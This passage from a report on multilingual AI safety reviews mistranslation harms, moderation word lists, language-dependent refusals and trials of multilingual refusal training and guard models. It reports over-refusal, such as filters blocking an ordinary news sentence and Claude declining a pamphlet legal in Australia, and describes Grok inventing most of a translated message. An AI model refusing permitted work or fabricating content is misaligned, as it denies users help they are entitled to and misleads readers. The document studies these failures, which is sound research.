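|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Tigrinya | Insecticide |
| Smallpox | Tigrinya | Syphilis |
| Fever | Tigrinya | Coughing |
| Stool | Amharic | Chair |
| Seizure | Amharic | Erosion |
| Blood count | Amharic | Blood pressure |

The raters found that 46.6% of the translated discharge notes and 38.5% of the general health information did not convey the meaning adequately. In both languages, more than 17% of the mistranslations in the discharge notes could have led to a high clinical risk.

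These figures are not everyday error rates, because Nigatu and colleagues selected sentences to get a wide variety of errors. They chose sentences by their number of medical terms and by how much each had changed after back-translation, sampling from three bands that ranged from large changes to almost none.

An invented example shows how such sampling can raise the rate. Suppose that 80% of ordinary sentences hardly change, 15% change somewhat and 5% change a lot, and that the error rates in these bands are 20%, 60% and 90%. The rate for ordinary text is

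0.80 × 20% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.05 × 90% = 29.5%.

A test that takes equal numbers from the three bands would find 56.7%.

Several of the errors resemble those in the tests of word meaning. English "stool" can mean faeces or a seat, and Google Translate used the word for a seat. The Amharic for "blood count" is literally "amount of blood", which is an everyday expression for blood pressure. The smallpox error may involve a false friend. The Amharic word for smallpox is *fentata*, and the Tigrinya translation was *fintata*, which the raters understood as syphilis. The system may have carried the word over from Amharic, although Nigatu and colleagues do not suggest this.

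Other errors came from missing words. "Strict non-weight bearing" became an instruction to bear weight, and one Amharic translation gave the dose of amoxicillin but left out the drug's name. Omissions were more common among the life-threatening errors than among those with a high but lesser risk. *Error Analysis of Tigrinya* (2023) had already found that mistranslation and omission were the most frequent errors in three public systems, Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and Lesan. One of the two initial raters of the translations for Nigatu and colleagues works for Lesan, a competitor of Google, but the doctor's check makes a serious bias unlikely.

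Nigatu and colleagues then tried to prevent the errors without changing Google Translate, either by having a language model reword the English first or by translating it into Arabic and then into the target language. Both methods helped with ambiguous English. For example, Google Translate had rendered a "progressing" disease as an improving one, and going through Arabic corrected this. But "antibiotics" became "insecticide" in Tigrinya with either method, so ambiguous English did not cause that error. Google Translate probably had no suitable Tigrinya word.

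Rewording also caused new errors. The language model replaced "stump" with "remaining part of your hand" in a note that did not say which limb the patient had lost.

The experiment used test sentences, so it does not show that any patient came to harm. The risk is realistic, though, because Nigatu and colleagues cite earlier findings that doctors use Google Translate when they have no interpreter. The experiment also provides no evidence about refusal, since nobody had asked for anything harmful. A safeguard designed to detect dangerous requests would not be expected to stop a hospital letter. A mistranslation can therefore be dangerous even when every safeguard works as intended.

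Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa told Rest of World that large technology companies concentrate on risks such as deception and bioweapons and pay little attention to language failures. Tech Policy Press makes a similar criticism, that safety tests for the most advanced models seldom include the languages concerned. Few system reports describe safety work in several languages, which supports this criticism.

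### Mistranslated names and greetings

Errors in social media posts attract more attention, especially when they involve politicians. In January 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, posted a polite thank-you on X in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, after the Maldivian president sent greetings for India's Republic Day. Deccan Herald's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM Modi Reply to Maldives President* reports that Grok's translation instead accused the Maldivian government of taking part in "anti-India campaigns". Grok left the Dhivehi word for "thank you" untranslated at the start and later rendered it as the name of a government.

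Most of the translated message was invented. It was believable because the two countries had recently quarrelled, and readers who knew no Dhivehi could not spot the error. X soon showed a corrected translation, but screenshots of the first one were already circulating.

A second error by Grok was easier to notice. Modi had praised Smit Machchhar, an airline captain who was injured in an attack in his cockpit, and the English translation called him "Captain Mosquito Smith". According to The Free Press Journal's *Flydubai Flight FZ1073 Stabbing*, Grok had translated the surname as if it were the Hindi word *machchhar* ("mosquito"). The Hindi script has no capital letters to mark a name, but the context made clear that this was one, because the word followed a title and a first name.

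When a commentator called the translation terrible, Grok produced a new one with the correct name. The complaint, as the newspaper quotes it, did not give the name, so Grok seems to have had enough information to translate the post correctly the first time but failed to use it. Models in the laboratory tests of name translation made similar mistakes, even when given the right database entry.

Such errors are older than today's chatbots. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". The police released him after a few hours. In January 2020, while China's president, Xi Jinping, was on a state visit to Myanmar, Facebook translated his name from Burmese into an English obscenity. The company apologised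 and said that its Burmese data had not contained the name, so the system had guessed.

The consequences of these errors depended largely on how people responded. Nobody could believe the captain's new name, so it became a joke. The police made an arrest based on the translation of the Arabic caption, which an Arabic speaker could have corrected in seconds.

### Words that moderation rules treat as harmful

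Moderation rules can also go wrong without a translation error. The Arabic word *shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of wars, crimes and accidents, and it is a common personal name. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to treat the word as praise whenever a post applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. It removed these posts, even when they were news reports or neutral discussion.

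In March 2024, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation, published an opinion on the rule. The rule in effect applied one sense of the word to every use, and the Board concluded that it restricted far too much legitimate speech. The Board recommended removing such posts only if they also contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule. Meta said in July 2024 that it would end the blanket ban and look for those signs.

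*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested what happens when a system relies on words alone. It covers five open systems, and the simplest flags any text containing a word from HurtLex, a public list of offensive words. The makers of HurtLex started with an Italian source and extended it to more than 50 languages, partly by automatic translation.

The test sentences came from two public sets for hate-speech detection, in 11 languages. One group was harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because it quoted an insult in order to reject it. The other group was hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. If f is the share of harmless sentences that a system flags and m is the share of hateful ones that it misses, then

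balanced accuracy = ½[(1 − f) + (1 − m)],

and a system that flags sentences at random scores about 0.5. The table gives the word list's results for five of the languages, with the scores of individual native speakers for comparison. The test set writes Hindi in the Latin alphabet, as many people do online.

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Balanced accuracy, word list | Balanced accuracy, native speakers |
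|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 54.3% | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin alphabet) | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The word list was no better than chance in any language, but its errors differed between languages. In English, it flagged more than half of the harmless sentences. In Hindi, it flagged nothing, because the list contains Hindi words only in their usual script. Across the 11 languages, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.91, so speakers of a language tended to face one error or the other, depending on how much of the language the list covered. Reporting only wrongly flagged sentences would make Hindi appear to be the most fairly treated language.

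Sabadin and colleagues also checked how much of the difference between languages could be due to chance. Results for the best and worst of several languages always differ somewhat, even if a system treats them all alike. With ten languages, 100 sentences in each and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, the expected difference between the best and worst is 9.2 percentage points. The share of harmless sentences that the word list flagged differed by 52.7 points between English and Hindi, compared with 8.5 points expected by chance. Any report that picks out the worst of many languages needs a similar check.

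The test puts word lists at a disadvantage because its hateful sentences contain none of the words that such lists are meant to detect. The few hateful sentences that the list caught mostly mentioned a group, with words such as "gay" or "black", and the same words caused many of its false alarms. Large platforms also combine word lists with other methods. The four trained systems in the study did better overall, but unevenly across languages.

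All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which sells software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and two of them founded it. They argue that systems should recognise a message's function, such as asking a child to keep a secret, rather than its words. The study shows the weakness of the existing systems but does not test this alternative.

Failing to remove harmful posts can be worse than removing harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Amnesty International, which found that Meta's moderation had failed to detect and respond properly to posts against Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. The finding covers Meta's whole moderation effort, including staff, so it is not evidence about a particular classifier.

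Language models' filters can also work differently depending on the language. In March 2024, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues had two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, translate 997 everyday sentences in 20 directions between English and four Slavic languages. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing in 109 cases (0.55%) and PaLM 2 in 23 (0.12%). All the sentences affected mentioned subjects such as drugs, sex or explosives.

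A request to translate an English news sentence into Czech triggered a content filter, although a request to translate it into Polish succeeded. The sentence described an apartment that exploded when an official arrived. Since the English was the same, the filter may have reacted to the Czech text the model was producing. The difference may also have been chance, because a filter can give different results on repeated attempts when a text scores near its threshold. The models are out of date, but the example shows over-refusal of an ordinary news sentence in a language with plenty of text on the web.

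### An audit in Persian and English

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots' answers in Persian and English during the 2026 Iran War. According to Israel National News, its researchers sent eight prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok between 9 and 30 March and collected 800 responses. If the responses were split evenly, each chatbot answered each prompt 12 or 13 times in each language.

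ADL concluded that all four models rejected antisemitic claims less firmly in Persian than in English. For example, nearly all of Gemini's English answers agreed that Iran spreads antisemitism, but few of its Persian answers did.

One prompt was a question about whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a translation of a derogatory Persian word that is common in everyday speech. In Persian, the models answered it as a question about political science and rarely mentioned antisemitism. They may not have recognised the word as derogatory, or they may have recognised this and passed over it, as they did with many customs hidden in longer requests. The insult is more obvious in English because "Jewlike" is not an ordinary word, so readers will notice the reference to Jews. The Persian word is familiar, and much of the text in which a model has seen it probably uses it without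 comment. Asking the chatbots what the word means, as in the test proposed for *bomba*, would help to show whether they recognise it as derogatory.

Other differences seem to have little to do with word meaning. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none. Gemini named the war and mentioned American casualties in English, but in Persian it described what a future conflict would probably look like. The products appear to have searched the web for the English questions and relied on older training data for the Persian ones. If so, part of the gap comes from what triggers a web search, and even a model that understood Persian perfectly would have given outdated answers.

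ADL is a campaigning organisation, and it both selected the prompts and judged the answers. People disagree about what counts as antisemitic, particularly in questions about a war involving Iran, which is a reason for caution about ADL's judgements of tone. Others can much more easily check the missing links and the answers that treated the war as hypothetical. Eight prompts are also too few to estimate how often Persian speakers receive worse answers in general.

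The audit found a difference in answer quality between languages in widely used products from four companies. It did not measure refusals, and a chatbot that answers an offensive question with a hedged essay has not given dangerous instructions, so the results do not add to the evidence on unsafe-response rates.

### Political answers that change with the language

Governments can influence what a model learns about a word by influencing what people write. In May 2026, researchers at American universities published a study in *Nature* on chatbots' answers to political questions in different languages. The Associated Press story *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) gives an example. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends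 on how you define "democracy".

The researchers concluded that American models are open to foreign influence when they train on non-English text that governments have shaped. They found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to change the chatbots' output. A government's control of its own country's press and web would be enough to change it, because the models learn from whatever text remains.

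The translation of "democracy" in this example is correct, so no correction to it would make the two answers agree. The Chinese government describes its own system as a "whole-process people's democracy", so a good deal of Chinese text uses the word for a one-party state. The word has an exact dictionary counterpart, but the writing around it differs, much as in the cases where a request keeps its meaning but loses its threatening tone.

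A model's answer can also depend on which country the request is about, even when the language stays the same. In July 2026, the Oversight Board published a test of ten commercial models, including some from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. As a user in Australia, it made seven kinds of political request in English, such as asking for a critical pamphlet or a limerick about a leader. ABC News reports that the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United Kingdom than in countries where such criticism is a crime, such as Cambodia, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. For example, Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write one against the king of Thailand.

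Such a pamphlet is legal in Australia, so the refusals look excessive. A cautious answer would make more sense for a user in Thailand, who could go to prison for distributing it. The Board could not determine the cause, but it suggested bias in the training data or a decision by the companies to avoid legal risk. These would need different remedies.

The Board used only English, so its results cannot show whether the models would refuse more or less often in Thai. The *Nature* study did vary the language. Asking for the same pamphlets about the same leaders in English, Thai and Arabic would show how far the two effects overlap, much as the Korean experiment did by varying language and setting separately.

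## Trials of remedies: safety training and filters in many languages

To close a language gap, developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests in more languages or add a guard model that covers those languages. Both approaches lower the unsafe-response rate, often by a lot, but can also increase over-refusal.

### Preference training in twelve languages

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a model on preference pairs. For a harmful request, the better answer is a refusal and the worse one is harmful. Training has four steps:

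1. Keep an unchanged copy of the model for reference.
2. Compare the probability that the model gives to each answer with the probability in the copy.
3. Adjust the model so that the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer.
4. Repeat with the other pairs.

For each pair, the adjustment reduces

loss = −log σ(β(g_better − g_worse)),

where g is the rise in the logarithm of an answer's probability since training began, β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the copy, and σ turns any number into a probability. At the start, both values of g are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises g to 5 for the refusal and lowers it to −15 for the harmful answer, the loss falls to −log σ(2), or 0.13. The formula rewards a refusal whether or not the model has understood what makes the request harmful.

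Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested whether English pairs are enough. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Language models wrote the harmful requests directly in each language instead of translating them. Reviewers checked 1,200 of the refusals and found them all valid.

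The experiment started from two versions of Llama 3.1 that had their refusal direction removed and answered most harmful requests. The table shows how often they gave unsafe responses after training on different sets of languages, with 1,400 test requests per language. The six better-resourced languages are English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

| Training pairs | 8B model, better-resourced languages | 8B model, other six | 70B model, better-resourced languages | 70B model, other six |
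|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six better-resourced languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough. After training on English alone, the larger model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all twelve languages. The twelve-language set was also twelve times as large as the English one, so some of the improvement may come from more examples. But training on the six better-resourced languages, with six times as many pairs as English alone, still left the Slovenian rate at 11.1%, which suggests that the choice of languages matters too.

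The smaller model's results don't support the conclusion, because its average unsafe-response rate was slightly lower after English-only training than after training on all twelve languages. One likely reason is that it often switched to English. The share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal still withholds harmful help from a Slovak speaker, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to refuse in Slovak. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had an unsafe-response rate of at most 2% on the same test, almost always refused with the same English sentence.

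Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. After training on English pairs, its unsafe-response rate in Latvian was 6.2%. Training on Latvian pairs led to higher rates, 8.1% in Latvian and 35% in English. English may have worked so well because the original Llama had learned to refuse mainly from English examples, and removing one direction probably did not erase everything it had learned. English pairs might help less in other languages if the model had never learned to refuse.

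The training had little effect on scores on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages. After training on all twelve languages, the average score fell from 52.4% to 52.0% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 72.7% for the larger one. However, a judge model detected more mistakes in the language of the answers, especially in the less-resourced languages.

Exam questions rarely look harmful, so these scores can't show whether the models began to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. The risk is real because every request in RefusEU is harmful and the better answer is always a refusal. The main results do not include an over-refusal rate.

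### Matched harmful and harmless requests

*How I Aligned Your Model* describes a method that produces harmless examples along with the harmful ones. It can be illustrated with the newspaper crossword from the first section:

1. A language model takes the English request "Where can I find the solution to this week's prize crossword?" and replaces the words that make it harmful with a labelled slot: "Where can I find the solution to [puzzle]?"
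2. The model translates this template. The template is harmless on its own, so the model has no reason to refuse.
3. It fills the slot in the target language, once with "this week's prize crossword" and once with "last week's crossword". Where possible, it also makes a version with a local newspaper.
4. A judge model checks the wording and whether each version is as harmful or harmless as intended.

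The labels may prevent some errors of meaning. A slot labelled "illicit substance" shows which sense of "drugs" is meant, so a model should be less likely to repeat the mistake of MultiJail's Bengali translator, who chose the word for medicine.

The researchers expanded 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million training prompts in 44 languages, and 200 requests from another source into a test in 60 languages. Safety experts who spoke 11 of the languages made 600 judgements on a sample. They rated the prompts as natural (4.43 out of 5) and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, but with only 65% of the "harmless" ones. The expansion therefore usually preserved harmful intent, but many prompts labelled harmless still seemed harmful to the experts, so over-refusal rates on this test are probably too high.

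The researchers trained four small open models on refusals, helpful answers to the harmless prompts and general instructions, and then used DPO. The table shows the results on the 60-language test for models that had already received ordinary safety training. The last two columns give balanced accuracy, calculated from the other four columns.

| Model | Unsafe responses, before | Unsafe responses, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after | Balanced accuracy, before | Balanced accuracy, after |
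|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 6.0% | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Three of the models became better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. Olmo's unsafe-response rate fell by 18.6 points, but its over-refusal rate rose by almost as much, 17.1 points.

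Results improved about as much in languages missing from the training set as in those it included. This is encouraging for languages that no safety dataset covers, although the test still requires a model that can translate into them.

All four models became worse at mathematics. On a set of school problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5% and Olmo's from 83.0% to 76.2%. The researchers suggest that the general instructions in the training mix may have been poor, so better ones might avoid some of this loss.

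Public tests by other groups gave less favourable results. On a set of prompts that often lead to toxic text, where a lower score is better, Llama's score worsened from 4.4 to 6.1 and Apertus 8B's from 4.7 to 5.8, while the other two models improved. On OR-Bench, a widely used over-refusal test, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. A judge model rated about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so some of those refusals may be justified. Even so, Llama's good balance in the table may depend partly on test prompts that resemble its training prompts.

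The versions with local names and institutions produced unsafe answers about as often as otherwise identical generic versions, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours involved were the same for both. A developer who trained a model only on generic versions could therefore miss many failures.

### Training a small part of the model

Both methods adjust the model according to its answers, regardless of which parts of the model produce a refusal. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for those parts and changed less than 1% of each model's parameters.

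They scored individual neurons, the single numbers inside each layer's processing, by how much they contributed to refusals. They kept those that ranked high for refusals of harmful requests but not for ordinary answers. They then connected neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changed the other. They call the resulting network a safety pathway. For English and another language L, the shared pathway is the overlap,

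P_shared = P_English ∩ P_L.

The researchers tested whether the shared pathway contributes to refusals by replacing its activations with their average values on harmless requests. Qwen3-8B's unsafe-response rate rose from 32.5% to 91.7%, but was 32.3% when they made the same change to a random pathway of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. The shared pathway therefore helps to cause refusals in both models.

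The training method changes the whole English pathway because the shared part is small and doesn't contain the complete refusal mechanism. The training examples are harmful English requests with refusals, plus translations of both. Miao and colleagues expect that strengthening the English pathway will also route requests in other languages through it.

On MultiJail, the average rate of unsafe responses across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili fell from 34.9% to 4.6% for Llama and from 12.3% to 2.3% for Gemma 2 9B. In Bengali, Llama's rate fell from 49.5% to 10.8%. Scores on general tests hardly changed. Ordinary DPO lowered the average rates to 17.1% for Llama and 11.5% for Gemma.

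Miao and colleagues repeated the training on random pathways of the same size to check whether the choice of pathway mattered. These are the unsafe-response rates on MultiJail in twelve languages:

| Model | Before training | Random pathway | Safety pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

The choice of which part of the model to train made a large difference in Gemma and Qwen3. In Llama, training a random part produced most of the improvement, so the training examples probably mattered more than which part was trained. In Gemma, a standard method that trains about 1% of the parameters also worked as well as training the safety pathway. The figures for Qwen3 are less reliable, because its starting rates differ between parts of the paper in a way that suggests a mix-up.

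As in RefusEU, how much English examples helped depended on the model. Training on English alone reduced Gemma's MultiJail rate to 3.9%, close to the 2.3% reached with translations included. For Qwen3, the rates were 23.4% with English alone and 8.3% with translations. When Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma's training, the average rate in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

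On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. XSTest was written in English and the paper gives only one rate per model, so the results do not show whether over-refusal increased in Bengali or Swahili.

The judge model is another source of doubt. GPT-4o graded the answers, and Miao and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. The verdicts matched on 97% of answers in English but only 65% in Swahili, 66% in Nepali and 67% in Bengali. Both sets of verdicts showed an improvement after training, so the improvement is probably real, but the Swahili rate of 5.7% after training is much less precise than it looks.

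### PolyGuard and the problem of inherited labels

A guard model leaves the main model unchanged, so it can't make that model worse at mathematics. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.91 million examples in 17 languages and trained three guard models on them. About 1.47 million of the examples are machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots.

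The translated examples kept the labels of the English originals. If a translator renders "narcotics" as "medicine", the Bengali or Hindi request becomes harmless but is still labelled "harmful", and the guard model learns to block questions about medicine.

To check for such errors, Kumar and colleagues had three people review 50 texts in each language. They rated the translations at 81 out of 100 on average and labelled both the English text and the translation as harmful or safe. Agreement between the majority labels for the two versions was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the same people labelled both versions, which probably raised the agreement. Different people labelling the same text agreed much less (0.46).

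A sample of 50 is also too small to find rare errors. If a share p of the translations are seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample contains none of them is

(1 − p)⁵⁰.

For p = 4%, roughly the share of bad translations that native speakers found in MultiJail, this is 13%. The sample would most likely contain only one or two bad translations, too few to show which words cause them.

Kumar and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score,

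F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of blocked texts that are really harmful and R is the share of harmful texts that the guard model blocks. On their own test, the best PolyGuard model scored 87% for harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 scored 68%. On MultiJail, PolyGuard scored about 94% in English and 86% in the other languages, compared with 80% and 78% for Llama Guard 3.

Nearly all the requests in MultiJail are harmful, so a guard model can get a high F1 score on it without being able to recognise harm. If a share h of the requests are harmful, a guard model that blocks everything scores 2h / (1 + h). GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the MultiJail requests as mostly or entirely harmless. If those ratings are right, h is 0.857 and blocking everything would score 92%, more than PolyGuard scored outside English. Kumar and colleagues used different labels, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

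The results were much worse on XSafety, where PolyGuard's score fell from 72% in English to 35% in other languages. Google's moderation service scored higher than PolyGuard in those languages, at 42%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that PolyGuard scored poorly because XSafety's prompts are shorter than those in PolyGuard's training data.

### CultureGuard and checking labels by back-translation

CultureGuard, a method from the chip company Nvidia, looks for translations that have changed a request from harmful to harmless or the reverse. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, used it to convert an English safety dataset into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese. It has four stages:

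1. **Sorting.** A language model separates requests that depend on a particular culture from general ones. A question about robbing a house is general, while a request for jokes about Jews depends on the culture.
2. **Adaptation.** Another model rewrites the culture-specific requests in English for the target country. For India, it might replace Jews with Sardars, a common name for Sikh men. Four models then label the new version, and it stays in the dataset only if the majority label matches the original one.
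3. **Translation.** Google Translate translates the adapted and general texts.
4. **Filtering.** The text is translated back into English, and a guard model labels both the English source and the back-translation. The example stays only if the two labels match. A judge model then removes translations with low scores for accuracy and fluency.

If T is translation, B is back-translation and ℓ is the safety label, the filter keeps a text x when

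ℓ(x) = ℓ(B(T(x))).

The filter would remove MultiJail's mistranslated request about warming a car, because its label would change from harmful to harmless. But it would probably keep the mistranslation of a request about a nuclear attack on a country as one about letting the country build nuclear weapons, because the label would stay the same.

Joshi and colleagues accept small changes of this kind. They argue that an example with a slightly different meaning is still useful for training a guard model if its label is right. This is reasonable, but an ambiguous word can make the label wrong. If a program translates "drugs" into a Bengali word for medicine and then translates that word back as "drugs", the filter misses the error and the example keeps its English label, "harmful". The filter can also discard a good translation when the mistake is in the back-translation.

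The adaptation stage keeps only requests whose label stays the same, so it removes those that are harmless in one country and harmful in another, such as a joke about a head of state. These are some of the cases where cultural adaptation matters most. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5, and Joshi and colleagues report that the model sometimes changed little or nothing.

They also trained a guard model on plain translations for comparison. It averaged 81.7 over eight tests, compared with 82.8 for the version with cultural adaptation. The 1.1-point difference is small, as was the effect of a Korean setting on harmful answers.

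Neither dataset covers Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic or Bengali. Joshi and colleagues report that training on four or more languages helped their guard model with languages outside that training, but their examples, such as Dutch, Danish and Korean, all have plenty of text on the web.

Another type of guard model uses similarities in how the main model represents different languages. OmniGuard, which Joshi and colleagues discuss, is a small classifier that works on these internal representations. It takes little compute to run, but developers have to build a separate one for each model. It probably also works poorly in languages where harmful and harmless requests produce nearly the same activations, as Ifebi and colleagues found they do in Guaraní.

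### Who receives the wrongful refusals

Over-refusal affects some languages more than others. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested four open models on 300 harmless requests that look harmful, which GPT-4o translated from English. The table shows how many of the 100 hardest requests each model refused, and the average of the four results.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B | Average |
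|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 | 15.3 |
| Thai | 7 | 16 | 41 | 10 | 18.5 |
| Korean | 11 | 25 | 33 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Chinese | 10 | 25 | 37 | 22 | 23.5 |
| Arabic | 14 | 25 | 46 | 14 | 24.8 |
| Vietnamese | 19 | 26 | 53 | 16 | 28.5 |
| French | 33 | 23 | 46 | 15 | 29.3 |
| Ukrainian | 19 | 39 | 52 | 9 | 29.8 |

On average, the models refused the fewest of these requests in English and about twice as many in Vietnamese, French and Ukrainian. A shortage of training text can't explain the pattern, since French has far more text on the web than Thai. The results also varied greatly between models. Gemma refused more than half of the requests in Vietnamese and Ukrainian, while Qwen3 refused fewer in Ukrainian than in English. With 100 requests per language, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

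A model can also become less helpful without refusing, for example by leaving out practical details. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared each model with a copy that lacked the refusal direction. GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer, and their measure is

safety cost = P(the copy's answer is more helpful than the original model's),

with a tie counting as half. They then subtracted the English cost from the cost in each other language. The average difference for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai was 19.3 points for Gemma and 10.9 for Qwen2.5, but only 0.6 for Llama and −10.3 for Qwen3. The paper's claim that speakers of other languages consistently pay more is therefore true of two of the four models.

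A cost of 50% means that the two versions are equally helpful. Gemma's cost was 17.5% in English and 38.6% in Thai, so GPT-5-mini usually preferred the original, safety-trained model even in Thai. Removing the refusal direction may have damaged the copy in other ways. Safety training compared less favourably in Thai than in English, but the result does not show that it made Thai answers less helpful overall.

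Two checks suggest that the difference between languages in Gemma and Qwen2.5 is real. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the gaps shrank but were still 13.3 and 8.0 points. For ordinary requests that do not look harmful, the gaps fell to 6.2 and −0.1 points, so most of the difference seems to arise when a request resembles a harmful one.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's cost is lower outside English because its safety training has less effect there. The unsafe-response rates only partly fit this explanation. On MultiJail, Qwen3 gave unsafe responses 10.2% of the time in Korean and 6.7% in English, but also 6.7% in Thai and only 3.5% in Chinese.

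They obtained more direct evidence by training two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point. One received 20,000 English safety examples and the other received ordinary instructions in six languages. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, so the English safety examples evidently affected answers in other languages differently. However, the comparison also replaced multilingual instructions with English text, and this change of language may explain part of the result.

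Over-refusal tests are especially hard to translate. A quarter of the XSTest requests in this experiment depend on words with two senses, and another quarter on figurative language. In English, to "kill" a Python process means to stop a program. A translator who uses an ordinary word for "stop" removes the ambiguity that makes the request a useful test, while one who uses the word for killing a person makes the request sound more alarming than the original.

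Native speakers rated the Korean and Chinese translations at almost 4.8 out of 5 for preserving meaning. But a faithful translation can still lose the ambiguity, and the ratings did not cover Vietnamese, French or Ukrainian. Translated tests also leave out words that are ambiguous only in the target language, such as Spanish *bomba*, so they may miss some of the wrongful refusals its speakers receive.

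### Better understanding or more refusals

The template trials provide the best evidence that training can do more than make models refuse more often. The harmful and harmless requests in these trials share most of their wording, yet three of the four models improved without a large rise in over-refusal.

But the models may have learned only which words call for a refusal, and tests built by the same method can't show whether those are the wrong words. Suppose a translation program always uses the Bengali word for medicine where the English request means narcotics. Training on these translations teaches the model to refuse questions about selling medicine, and a test translated by the same program counts those refusals as correct. The measured rate of unsafe responses falls, but the model becomes less useful to anyone who asks about medicine.

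MultiJail has the same weakness even though people translated it. After pathway training, a model that refuses the Bengali request about warming up a car scores the same as one that refuses a correctly translated request about stealing one. RefusEU avoids translation mistakes in individual requests because language models wrote the requests in each language, but its test gives credit for any refusal.

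None of the trials tested whether training made models read ambiguous words or names more accurately. Researchers could find out by running the *bomba* test before and after training. If the model began to refuse even the request about "pumping equipment", it would only have become more cautious.

Training a model to refuse more often may still be the right remedy where the model already recognises the harm, as is probably often the case in Hindi and Turkish. In Guaraní, the same training could easily produce indiscriminate refusals.

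### Results outside the developers' own data

Each of these remedies also had some success on data that its developers had not made. RefusEU training cut unsafe-response rates on two public toxicity tests from about 20% to below 5%. The pathway method did well on MultiJail and another public set, both translated from English. The template method had mixed results on public tests. For example, Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench was higher with it. The developers of all three remedies ran the tests themselves.

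Another team, Joshi and colleagues, also tested PolyGuard on eight test sets, where it averaged 83.1 against 63.9 for Llama Guard 3. This supports the earlier finding that PolyGuard is the better of the two. The result is not fully independent, because PolyGuard was one of the four models that checked the labels of CultureGuard's adapted requests, which form part of one test set.

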